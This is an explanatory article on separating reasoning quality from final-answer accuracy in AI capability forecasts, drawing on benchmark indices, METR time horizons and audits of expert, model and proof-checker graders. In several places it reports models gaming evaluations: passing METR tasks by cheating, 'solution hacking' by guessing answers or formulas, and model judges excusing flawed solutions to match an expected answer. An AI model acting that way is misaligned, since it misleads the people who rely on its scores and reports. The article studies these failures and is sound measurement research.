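# Measuring reasoning quality separately from answer accuracy in AI capability forecasts

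## What does a correct final answer leave out?

Forecasts of AI capability usually start from test scores. Researchers give a model a benchmark, a fixed set of problems shared across models, and a person, a program or another model compares its final answers with reference answers. The share that match is the model's final-answer accuracy. Most leading models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before or with the answer, but on most benchmarks nobody grades the trace. A model therefore gets full credit for a correct answer even if it reached it through a bad argument, a guess or a memory of the same question, and a forecast that extrapolates from the score includes that credit.

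Benchmark makers have good reasons to mark only final answers. A program can check that an answer equals 50 in a fraction of a second, and any two programs will agree. Checking an argument takes someone who understands it, and two experts may disagree about whether a skipped step matters. The ease of marking answers has also shaped how the field uses the word "reasoning". Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that companies announce gains in "reasoning" based on exact-match scores, so reasoning performance in practice often means answer accuracy.

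Some of the questions behind those scores need little reasoning. One that Nwadike and colleagues quote from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. To answer it, a model needs to remember the term "appeal to ignorance". Prior exposure can also make a harder question easy. A model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain type may have to work out the fourth, but after ten thousand it can complete the next one by following the pattern. If the test question itself was in the training data, the model can recall the answer. A correct answer gets the same score whether the model reasoned, followed a pattern or recalled it.

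### How a score becomes a date

In a common type of capability forecast, the forecaster chooses an indicator, estimates how fast it grows, and calculates when it will cross some threshold of interest.

One indicator in current use is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It merges many benchmarks into one scale, because single benchmarks wear out: once the best models score near 100%, the test can't separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistics behind it. They suppose that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

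score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

Here C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and α<sub>b</sub> is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model whose capability is half a unit above the difficulty scores about 73%. A fitting program then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

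The published index is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. The previous record was 169, and the new score was above the existing trend. That trend already included a 90% acceleration, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived.

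An index without natural units has no natural threshold either, so the last step of a forecast is to convert the predicted score into something easier to interpret. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models' scores rose by 0.55 a year in the index's original units. They extended that trend to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, then converted the score into a task length of 17 weeks of human work, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

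They converted into the units of the other indicator, the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is measured. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It runs each model six times on each task. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans took, and reads off the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than the human did.

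*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks were too short for reliable estimates above 16 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

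Those numbers are enough to calculate the third step. A January 2026 METR note by one of the original paper's main authors uses one month of work, or 167 hours, as the threshold and cites 2030 as the original trend's date for reaching it. Going from a 40-hour week in November 2026 to 167 hours takes just over two doublings. That puts the threshold in mid-2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in early 2028 at the older rate of seven months.

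Such forecasts go out of date quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the time horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that seven weeks later METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the newest Claude model, and the January forecast already looked much too low. The working week that Faisal reports matches Cotra's 80th percentile, though METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

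Both indicators count accepted results. The index uses only benchmark scores, not the reasoning behind them. The time horizon relies on automatic checks, although METR's staff also look for runs in which a model passed by cheating and rescore them, which corrects for one kind of undeserved credit. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the horizon may add little information beyond benchmark accuracy. Ho and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that their capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Agreement between the two indicators is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning is sound.

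### Right or wrong, sound or unsound

Reasoning is sound, as the term is used here, when its steps are valid and together establish the answer given. Suppose a problem asks for the final price of a $50 jacket after a shop raises the price by 20% and then takes $10 off. The correct answer is $50.

| Working | Answer | Reference answer | Mark | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of 50 is 10; 50 + 10 = 60; 60 − 10 = 50 | 50 | 50 | right | sound |
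| A rise followed by a cut cancels out, so the price is unchanged | 50 | 50 | right | unsound |
| 20% means $20; 50 + 20 = 70; 70 − 10 = 60 | 60 | 50 | wrong | unsound |
| 20% of 50 is 10; 50 + 10 = 60; 60 − 10 = 50 | 50 | 48 | wrong | sound |

Critics of answer-only marking worry about the second row, where the rule about cancelling is false but happens to give the correct answer for these numbers.

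The case in the last row gets less attention. Whoever wrote the reference answer misread the $10 cut as a 20% cut and got 48. Sound working leads to a true answer, so it is marked wrong only when the marking is at fault: the reference answer is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the marking program rejects "fifty dollars" because it accepts only numerals. A wrong reference answer also gives undeserved credit to any model that misreads the problem in the same way. Nwadike and colleagues cite audits in which correcting such errors changed headline accuracy and even the ranking of models.

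Wrong reference answers distort scores most near the top of the scale. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and that a correct answer never matches one of them. If a model's true error rate falls from 10% to 1%, its recorded error rate falls only from 14.5% to about 6%. The METR note gives an extreme case in which faulty tasks hold every model at 98%, so the estimated horizon at 99% reliability would be zero for all of them, however good they were. Bad reasoning behind correct answers inflates a score, while wrong reference answers mostly lower it, so an audit that checks only for bad reasoning will overstate the net error.

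The reasoning behind a correct answer matters when the user has no key to check against and must rely on the argument, as with a research plan or a judgement that some system is safe. It matters less to a company that can test a piece of code in service as easily as the benchmark did, because the company can discard the failures and keep the rest, and accuracy is close to the quantity it wants. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's update included a few tasks with no answer key. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that the two models at the top of Epoch's index fell short of the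 organisation's standard for employees on real tasks from its own work. Neither result shows that the models reasoned badly on the benchmarks, since missing context or taste could explain both, but they do show that a model can achieve a record score on checkable problems and still fail at work that is harder to mark.

### Validity, faithfulness and robustness

"Good reasoning" can mean several things that need separate tests. One is step validity, which means that each written step is true or follows from what came before. Someone who knows the subject can check this by reading the trace. Another is faithfulness, which means that the trace reflects the computation that actually produced the answer. Reading the trace isn't enough to check this, because a model might recall from its training data that the jacket costs $50 and then write out the derivation in the table's first row. Every step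 would be valid, but the trace would misreport where the answer came from.

There is a theoretical reason to expect models to use their reasoning traces for computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through a network of fixed depth. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a single pass can't in general carry out a computation whose number of steps must grow with the problem. A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and building on them later. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that evaluators should assess the trace directly, for both validity and faithfulness. Their argument shows that a model needs some written steps for some hard problems. It doesn't establish whether any particular trace is faithful, and a model can make false steps in a trace that it does use for computation.

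Robustness is whether the model can also solve other versions of the problem. A perturbation test checks this by changing the numbers, wording or conditions. If the final cut is $5 instead of $10, sound working gives $55 but the cancelling rule still gives $50, so the test exposes the bad rule without anyone reading the trace. A robust model can still give invalid reasoning, because it may solve every variant with a reliable procedure but include a false step when it describes that procedure. Another model may derive this answer validly and then fail when the problem is about a tent instead of a jacket.

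Of these properties, validity is the closest to what is measured in a forecast of sound reasoning. Robustness affects whether a benchmark score will carry over to other problems, and faithfulness matters most to people who want to use the trace to predict or monitor a model's behavior.

### Level and trend

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and an audit finds that it reached a third of those correct answers by unsound reasoning. Its sound share, the fraction of correct answers reached by sound reasoning, is then two thirds. Multiplying the sound share by final-answer accuracy gives a sound accuracy of 40%. The 20-point difference is the level gap, the amount by which final-answer accuracy currently overstates sound reasoning.

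A single audit can't show whether accuracy also overstates the rate of progress, because last year's sound share might have been two thirds too, or a half, or nearly one. The trend gap is the difference between the growth rates of accuracy and sound accuracy. In the invented figures below, the two models have identical accuracy.

| Year | Accuracy of both models | Sound accuracy, model A | Sound accuracy, model B |
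|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 45% | 55% |
| 4 | 80% | 55% | 60% |

Model A has a level gap of 25 points every year and no trend gap, because both of its series rise by 10 points a year. Model B starts with a gap of only 5 points, but its sound accuracy grows half as fast as its accuracy. An audit in year 4 alone would make A look worse, even though accuracy misstates the speed of progress only for B. A level gap still affects when a model reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, A's accuracy reaches it in year 4, and its sound accuracy reaches it two and a half years later if it keeps rising at the same rate.

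The gap between accuracy and sound accuracy can also narrow. Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, as Ho and colleagues note. A model that can work out 20% of the questions and guesses the rest will score 40%, and one that can work out 60% will score 70%. The accuracy trend understates progress in this example, because accuracy rises by 30 points while sound accuracy rises by 40.

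Any claim about a trend gap must specify the scale. Model A shows no gap in percentage points, but its sound accuracy grew by a factor of 2.2 while its accuracy grew by a factor of 1.6. The choice of scale also matters for time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

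A pattern close to model A's has appeared in METR's data, though it concerns human working times rather than reasoning. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months it shifts a forecast date by a little over four months, and faster growth would make that shift smaller.

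Epoch's index is even less sensitive to constant errors. If lucky answers raised every model's log-odds of success on a benchmark by the same amount, the fit would assign that benchmark a lower difficulty and leave the distances between models unchanged. Only undeserved credit that differs between models or generations would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler describes one bias of this kind that the public data could not rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time itself could be wrong. A similar bias would arise if the share of correct answers backed by sound reasoning changed as problems got harder or as training methods changed.

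## How is the quality of reasoning measured, and how reliable are the graders?

To estimate a sound share, a grader must read the reasoning traces behind correct answers and judge which are sound. The grader can be an expert, another language model or a proof-checking program. All three take more work than comparing two answers, and their mistakes carry over into the estimate.

### Expert marking

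Researchers judge other graders by how well they agree with experts, who can in principle catch any kind of error, from a slip in the algebra to a physical law applied where it doesn't hold. But expert grading is slow. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians took more than 500 hours to mark every step of 200 solutions that leading models had written to olympiad problems, or about two and a half hours per solution. At that rate, marking 12 models on a 1,000-question benchmark would take 30,000 hours, roughly 15 years of full-time work for one person.

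Experts also disagree with each other. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites about 90% agreement between markers in maths competitions where solutions either pass or fail. Agreement drops when markers have to make more detailed judgements. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators marked the same 18 physics traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% on which step was the first to go wrong.

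One way to handle disagreement between experts is to keep only the solutions on which they agree. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, added up to two more until three agreed, and discarded about 30% of the solutions. Even among the flawed olympiad-level solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed only about half the time. A grader that scores well on this set may do worse on ambiguous solutions like those removed.

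The results also depend on the rubric. Yeadon and colleagues marked the first false statement as the first error, even if the model later corrected it, but did not count a plausible claim without a proof as an error. Pandit and colleagues failed any step that lacked justification or built on an earlier mistake, so a trace that skips a proof could be flawed under their rubric but not under Yeadon and colleagues'. Neither rubric separates errors that the argument for the answer depends on from slips that make no difference. Yeadon and colleagues left that distinction out of their main labels because it would have required a second, less reliable judgement. An audit that treats every trace with an error as unsound will therefore understate the share of traces with sound reasoning.

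### Models as judges

To avoid the cost of experts, researchers often give the problem, the trace and a rubric to a language model and ask for a verdict. Raw agreement with experts can make such a judge look better than it is. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested inexpensive judges on 435 proofs, of which experts had passed only 22%. A judge that failed every proof without reading it would agree with the experts 78% of the time. Many researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa:

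κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that fails everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The inexpensive judges scored between 0.61 and 0.73.

Those were competition problems, while *LemmaBench* (2026) uses research-level lemmas. Experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted and confirmed 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proof. These percentages are rough because the experts reviewed only 10 to 20 proofs per model. They also saw only accepted proofs, so the review didn't measure how many correct proofs the judge rejected.

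Judges also differ in strictness. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) used three models to find solutions that reached the answer by an illegitimate shortcut. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each flagged about 26%, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. The judges made some mistakes because they didn't redo the work. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted the claim, but an expert who did the arithmetic found that the number equals 23² × 1867.

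### Step checkers

A step checker looks for the first false step instead of judging the whole solution. ProcessBench tests this with 3,400 solutions. In one, the problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, but then claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ). The checker should identify this step as the error because the identity has the wrong sign. The mistake leads to an answer of 28 instead of 152. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because later steps may follow validly from a false premise, which makes it debatable whether they are errors too. They score a checker by F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on clean ones, so a checker that passes every solution scores zero.

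Some step checkers are process reward models, which are trained to score each step. Developers can produce the training data cheaply by having a model continue from a given step many times and counting how often it reaches the correct final answer. Zheng and colleagues object that models often reach correct answers despite false steps, so this method can label a false step as good, just as answer-only marking can credit a solution that contains one. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, scored 32 on ProcessBench. A checker that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels scored 57, and o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they only prompted to find the error, scored 88.

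Harder problems and stronger models lower these scores. Pandit and colleagues found that a leading process reward model scored 78 on ProcessBench but 37 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5, the best of 29 graders, reached a balanced accuracy of 90% on whole solutions but only 71% when it had to name the first error. Balanced accuracy is the average of a grader's accuracy on flawed and clean cases, so a grader that guesses scores 50%. PRMBench, which *GPRM* (2026) uses alongside ProcessBench, requires graders to find every false step. However, it uses errors that a language model planted in correct solutions, and Pandit and colleagues warn that such errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers agents that use tools.

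A solution can also have valid steps but skip the work that the problem was meant to test. Ren and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers around it for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one matched. They count this as solution hacking, meaning that a shortcut replaced the derivation. But every number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the right six. The reasoning is therefore sound despite the shortcut, and a step checker would be right to pass it.

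This difference showed up when Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on solutions with correct answers. It passed 15% of 109 hacked solutions and flagged 53% of 117 clean ones for local slips. (They report a precision of about 42% for detecting hacks, but those two rates imply about 60%.) The rate of hacked solutions therefore can't be used in place of the rate of false steps.

### Formal proof checking

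Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Markers therefore don't have to argue about skipped steps. Lean is the most reliable grader of whether each step is valid.

Lean checks a proof against the theorem as written in code, but it can't check that the code expresses the intended theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. In a faithful version, there is a point x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If the translator swaps the order, the statement becomes that for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and someone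 who saw only this result would think that the model had proved the real theorem. Another faulty version omits the condition that the set is nonempty. That mistake is easier to discover because an empty set has no maximum point, so nobody can prove the statement.

Such mistakes are common in automatic translation. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Their own agent produced code that Lean accepted as well formed for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed a check on meaning, which required approval from two language models from different families. The models' joint verdict matched the human majority on 91.5% of a random sample. They rejected some faithful translations and rarely accepted an unfaithful one, so the true gap between the two pass rates is probably somewhat smaller.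 Even when Lean checks the proof, someone still has to judge whether the Lean statement means the same as the original.

Translating an argument into Lean can also remove the errors that the check is meant to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that turns students' written proofs into Lean, step by step. Experts found that it had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected code containing the mistake, and the system kept revising the code until the mistake was gone. Researchers who audited model traces this way would miss some errors for the same reason. Lean is also of little help with physics or chemistry problems where the hard part is choosing the right law or approximation, so auditors in those subjects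 depend on experts and model judges.

### Graders that know the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether showing a grader a benchmark's reference answers helps it check the reasoning or only the conclusion. They used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert-written questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces.

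Physicists and AI models then labelled the traces independently. The physicists marked 174 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 marked all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged its verdicts and also marked the traces independently, and Claude gave a final verdict. On the traces that both groups covered, they agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 79.3% on whether the reasoning contained an error. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which group had proposed which label. Of the 237 traces, 130 had a correct answer and no error in the reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning.

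Eight other models graded the traces. Without the reference answer, their mean balanced accuracy was 0.637. Individual scores ranged from 0.525 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which flagged 94.5% of all traces, to 0.844 for Claude Fable 5. The mean rose to 0.712 when the prompt included the reference answer as an unverified suggestion, and to 0.796 when the prompt described it as known to be correct.

This apparent large improvement may not reflect better checking of reasoning, because a rule that flags a trace exactly when its final answer is wrong would score 0.888 without reading any steps. The rule would catch all 83 traces with wrong answers and raise no false alarms, but would miss all 24 traces that reach the correct answer but contain an error. The graders' gains followed a similar pattern, as the first two rows below show.

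| Change to the answer in the prompt | Traces | Change in share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None → true answer | 83 with a wrong answer | +30 points |
| None → true answer | 24 with a correct answer and an error | −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3) |
| True answer → the trace's own wrong answer | 82 with a wrong answer | −66 points |
| None → the trace's own wrong answer | the same 82 | −39 points |
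| True answer → another model's wrong answer | 50 with a correct answer and no error | +58 points |

The second row has only 24 traces, too few to establish that giving graders the true answer made them worse at finding hidden errors. But it gives no evidence that they got better, even though the prompt warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

The last three rows come from an experiment with seven of the graders. Yeadon and colleagues left each trace unchanged and swapped in a false reference answer. When the false answer matched the trace's wrong conclusion, graders flagged far fewer errors than they had with no reference answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a grader had named exactly the right step without a reference answer, it passed the trace once the false answer agreed with it. Even Claude Fable 5, a strong grader, saw its flag rate fall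 from 83% to 19%. When the false answer contradicted a clean trace, graders usually flagged a mistake that didn't exist. Of the 199 new flags, 165 were for a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that trusting a reliable reference answer is reasonable, since agreement with it is evidence that the reasoning is right, but many reference answers are unreliable. Of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective, and they corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions they kept. Ren and colleagues found defects in about 3% of the items in their sample, which also included olympiad problems. The swap experiment suggests that when a benchmark's wrong reference answers are left uncorrected, a grader will tend to approve bad reasoning that reproduces them and to find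 nonexistent errors in responses that get the question right.

Yeadon and colleagues recommend also testing graders without the reference answer. That won't remove the problem if the grader can work out the answer for itself. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) broke the reasoning in correct solutions to maths problems while keeping the answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the derivation with a circular argument. Nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. Yet o1 marked down only 25.2% of the broken solutions, GPT-5 marked down 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83.4%. Process reward models had similar failures. A group of 195 people caught 74.5%, though they saw only grade-school problems, while the models were also given harder ones.

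The models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked the flaw or made up an excuse for it. In one example, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution justifies the answer of 20 trucks with invented laws such as a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, and Sun and colleagues object that the model credited the solution with an equation that doesn't appear in it. The case is debatable, because the solution does contain the equation in words, as a remark that 20 and its double make 60. The models did worst on solutions with a deleted step, where people were also close to chance, and some readers would accept a missing step as an abbreviation.

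Sun and colleagues also tested whether the correct answer caused the leniency. They took broken solutions that four open-weight models had passed and raised the final answer by one. The models changed their verdicts in 51% to 87% of cases. This shows that their verdicts depended heavily on the answer, but not that they detected the original error, because the wrong answer was a new error. The swap experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, which left the traces unchanged, also supports the conclusion that verdicts depend on the answer.

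### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate if researchers know how often it makes them. Let θ be the true share of bad solutions. The judge's recall, r, is the share of bad solutions that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of good solutions that it flags. Its overall flag rate is then

flag rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

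θ = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, with r and f estimated from a human-labelled sample.

Ren and colleagues report the numbers needed to try this. Their final detector is a panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, which flags a solution as a hack if at least two of them do. No model judges its own work, so if a panel member wrote the solution, the other two must both flag it. To validate the detector, PhD-level experts in mathematics, physics and chemistry labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The published counts cover 293 of them.

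| | Experts: hack | Experts: clean |
|---|---|---|
| Panel flagged | 63 | 32 |
| Panel passed | 40 | 158 |

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, compared with 65% for a judge that passed everything. The counts imply a kappa of about 0.45, well below the figures for the inexpensive proof judges. The panel missed 40 of 103 hacks, a recall of 61.2%, and flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions, a false-alarm rate of 16.8%.

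The panel flagged 33.2% of the 3,528 solutions from 11 models in the main set. The corrected rate is (0.332 − 0.168) / (0.612 − 0.168), or about 37%. Because the expert sample contained only 103 hacks, the panel's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 70%. That uncertainty alone means the corrected rate could be anywhere from 47% (at the lowest recall) to 31% (at the highest).

The panel flagged 12.3% of Kimi K3's solutions. The same calculation puts the share of hacks at (0.123 − 0.168) / (0.612 − 0.168), or −10%, which is impossible. If the panel had flagged 16.8% of clean solutions, as it did in the expert sample, it would have flagged at least that share of Kimi K3's solutions even if none were hacks. Its false-alarm rate on Kimi K3 must therefore be lower than 16.8%. The rate must be lower still on easy problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions.

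The way Ren and colleagues chose the expert sample helps explain this. Hacks are unevenly spread, so they picked 107 solutions that an earlier version of the judge had flagged and 193 that it had passed. This gave the experts enough hacks to study, but it distorts both the recall and the false-alarm rate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 solutions are hacks, and that a judge flags 100 of the hacks and 80 of the clean solutions. Its recall is 50% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Experts then check half of the flagged solutions and a tenth of the rest. They will see about 50 hacks and 40 clean solutions that the judge flagged, and 10 hacks and 72 clean solutions that it passed. In this sample the judge appears to have a recall of 83% (50 of 60) and a false-alarm rate of 36% (40 of 112). Both are far too high because flagged solutions are overrepresented in the sample.

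The voting rule also differed. All the expert-labelled solutions came from the panel's own three members, so two judges voted on each one and both had to agree. For Kimi K3 and seven other models, three judges voted and two votes were enough. The experts never tested the panel under that rule.

Ren and colleagues describe all their hack rates as lower bounds because the panel's misses outnumber its false alarms. In the expert sample, the panel missed 40 hacks and wrongly flagged 32 clean solutions, but that balance depends on how common hacks are. When there are fewer hacks, the panel has fewer to miss and more clean solutions to flag by mistake. At the sample's error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a flag rate of about 30%, and below that the raw figure overstates hacking. The lower-bound claim is plausible for the 33.2% average, but the expert sample doesn't support it for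 the seven of 11 models with flag rates below the break-even point.

Ren and colleagues' second argument uses a different correction. They calculate the share of flagged solutions that experts confirmed as hacks and the share of passed solutions that experts reclassified as hacks, then apply each share to the matching part of the full set. Choosing extra flagged solutions doesn't distort these shares. In the example above, they are 50 of 90 and 10 of 82, which correctly give 100 + 100 = 200 hacks. For the three panel members, this correction raised the earlier judge's estimates from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. This is reasonable evidence that the judge undercounted hacks for those three models.

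It doesn't extend to the others, because the shares change with how common hacks are. With the shares from the table above (63 of 95 and 40 of 198), Kimi K3's hack rate would be 26%, and 21% of the solutions to easy problems would be hacks, which is hard to believe when the panel flagged 2.2%. The two corrections put Kimi K3 at −10% and 26%, so its true rate is unknown until experts label a sample of its solutions. Other studies rely on the same kind of transfer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for a judge's errors on a type of comparison that its labelled sample didn't include, and calls the assumption "plausible but untested".

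Grader error affects trends as well as levels. If recall (r) and the false-alarm rate (f) stay fixed, the flag rate changes by only r − f times the change in the true hack rate. The panel's r − f is 0.44, so a 10-point fall in the true hack rate would look like a 4.4-point fall. If recall changes, the flag rate can move even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose hacks stay at 30% while the panel's recall drops from 61% to 40% because newer models' traces are harder to check. The flag rate would fall from 30% to 24%, and reasoning would seem to have improved.

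There is some evidence that a judge validated on one generation of models could make different mistakes on the next. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave weaker models partial reasoning traces from 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. Traces from more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39, and there were signs that weak graders also found the less helpful traces harder to verify in maths and logic. The relationship between accuracy and helpfulness is loose, since Kimi K2 Thinking was among the most accurate models and its traces helped the most. Even so, researchers who want to compare generations will need experts to label a new sample for each one.

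## How often does a correct answer rest on unsound reasoning?

The two most detailed audits of recent models report very different rates. Ren and colleagues flagged as hacked 21% of GPT-5.5's correct answers, 21% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Yeadon and colleagues tested the same three models on physics questions and found that two of 154 correct answers, or 1.3%, lacked a valid argument. These results can both be right because the teams looked for different faults.

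### What counts as a hack

Under Ren and colleagues' definition, a solution is a hack if it reaches the correct answer but replaces an essential step with a shortcut that experts in the subject wouldn't accept. A solution can depart from the reference method and still be clean. To classify one, an auditor asks:

- whether the shortcut replaces the step that the problem tests, or only some incidental value
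- whether it bypasses the ability in question, or exercises it in another legitimate way
- whether the reasoning establishes the answer, or only shows that the answer fits some of the conditions.

The same technique can be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with two chemistry solutions that both test candidate compounds. In the clean one, the model has to identify a metal salt, and it first derives an equation whose only unknown is the metal's molar mass. It then tries iron, checks it against every condition, and uses the equation to rule out the rivals. In the hacked one, the model has to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalls thallium sulfate, confirms that it is 81% thallium, and stops without calculating the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). Those two would have failed, but thallium formate,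 at 82%, also comes close, so one approximate match is weak evidence.

The search for six consecutive primes is harder to classify. Ren and colleagues count it as a hack on all three tests, although the matching product proves the answer. The hack rate therefore includes both answers with little support and answers that a model reached by an unintended but conclusive method.

Ren and colleagues sort hacks into five strategies and a residual group. The percentages are shares of each subject's hacks.

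| Strategy | What the model does | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | closes in on a value by repeated calculation | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Enumeration | tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Pattern guessing | extends a few cases to a general rule | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Formula guessing | asserts a formula that it should derive | 44% | 66% | 19% |
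| Answer guessing | proposes an answer and checks only that it fits | 25% | 12% | 60% |
| Other | for example, drops a constraint and solves an easier problem | 7% | 19% | 15% |

In one case of pattern guessing, the task was to find a formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. The model used the tenth term, 16, to guess a multiplier of about 1.6, then chose the golden ratio, 1.618, because it fitted. The shares in the table are rough, since an expert and an early version of the judge named the same strategy for only 48% of the solutions they both flagged.

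### Harder problems, more hacks

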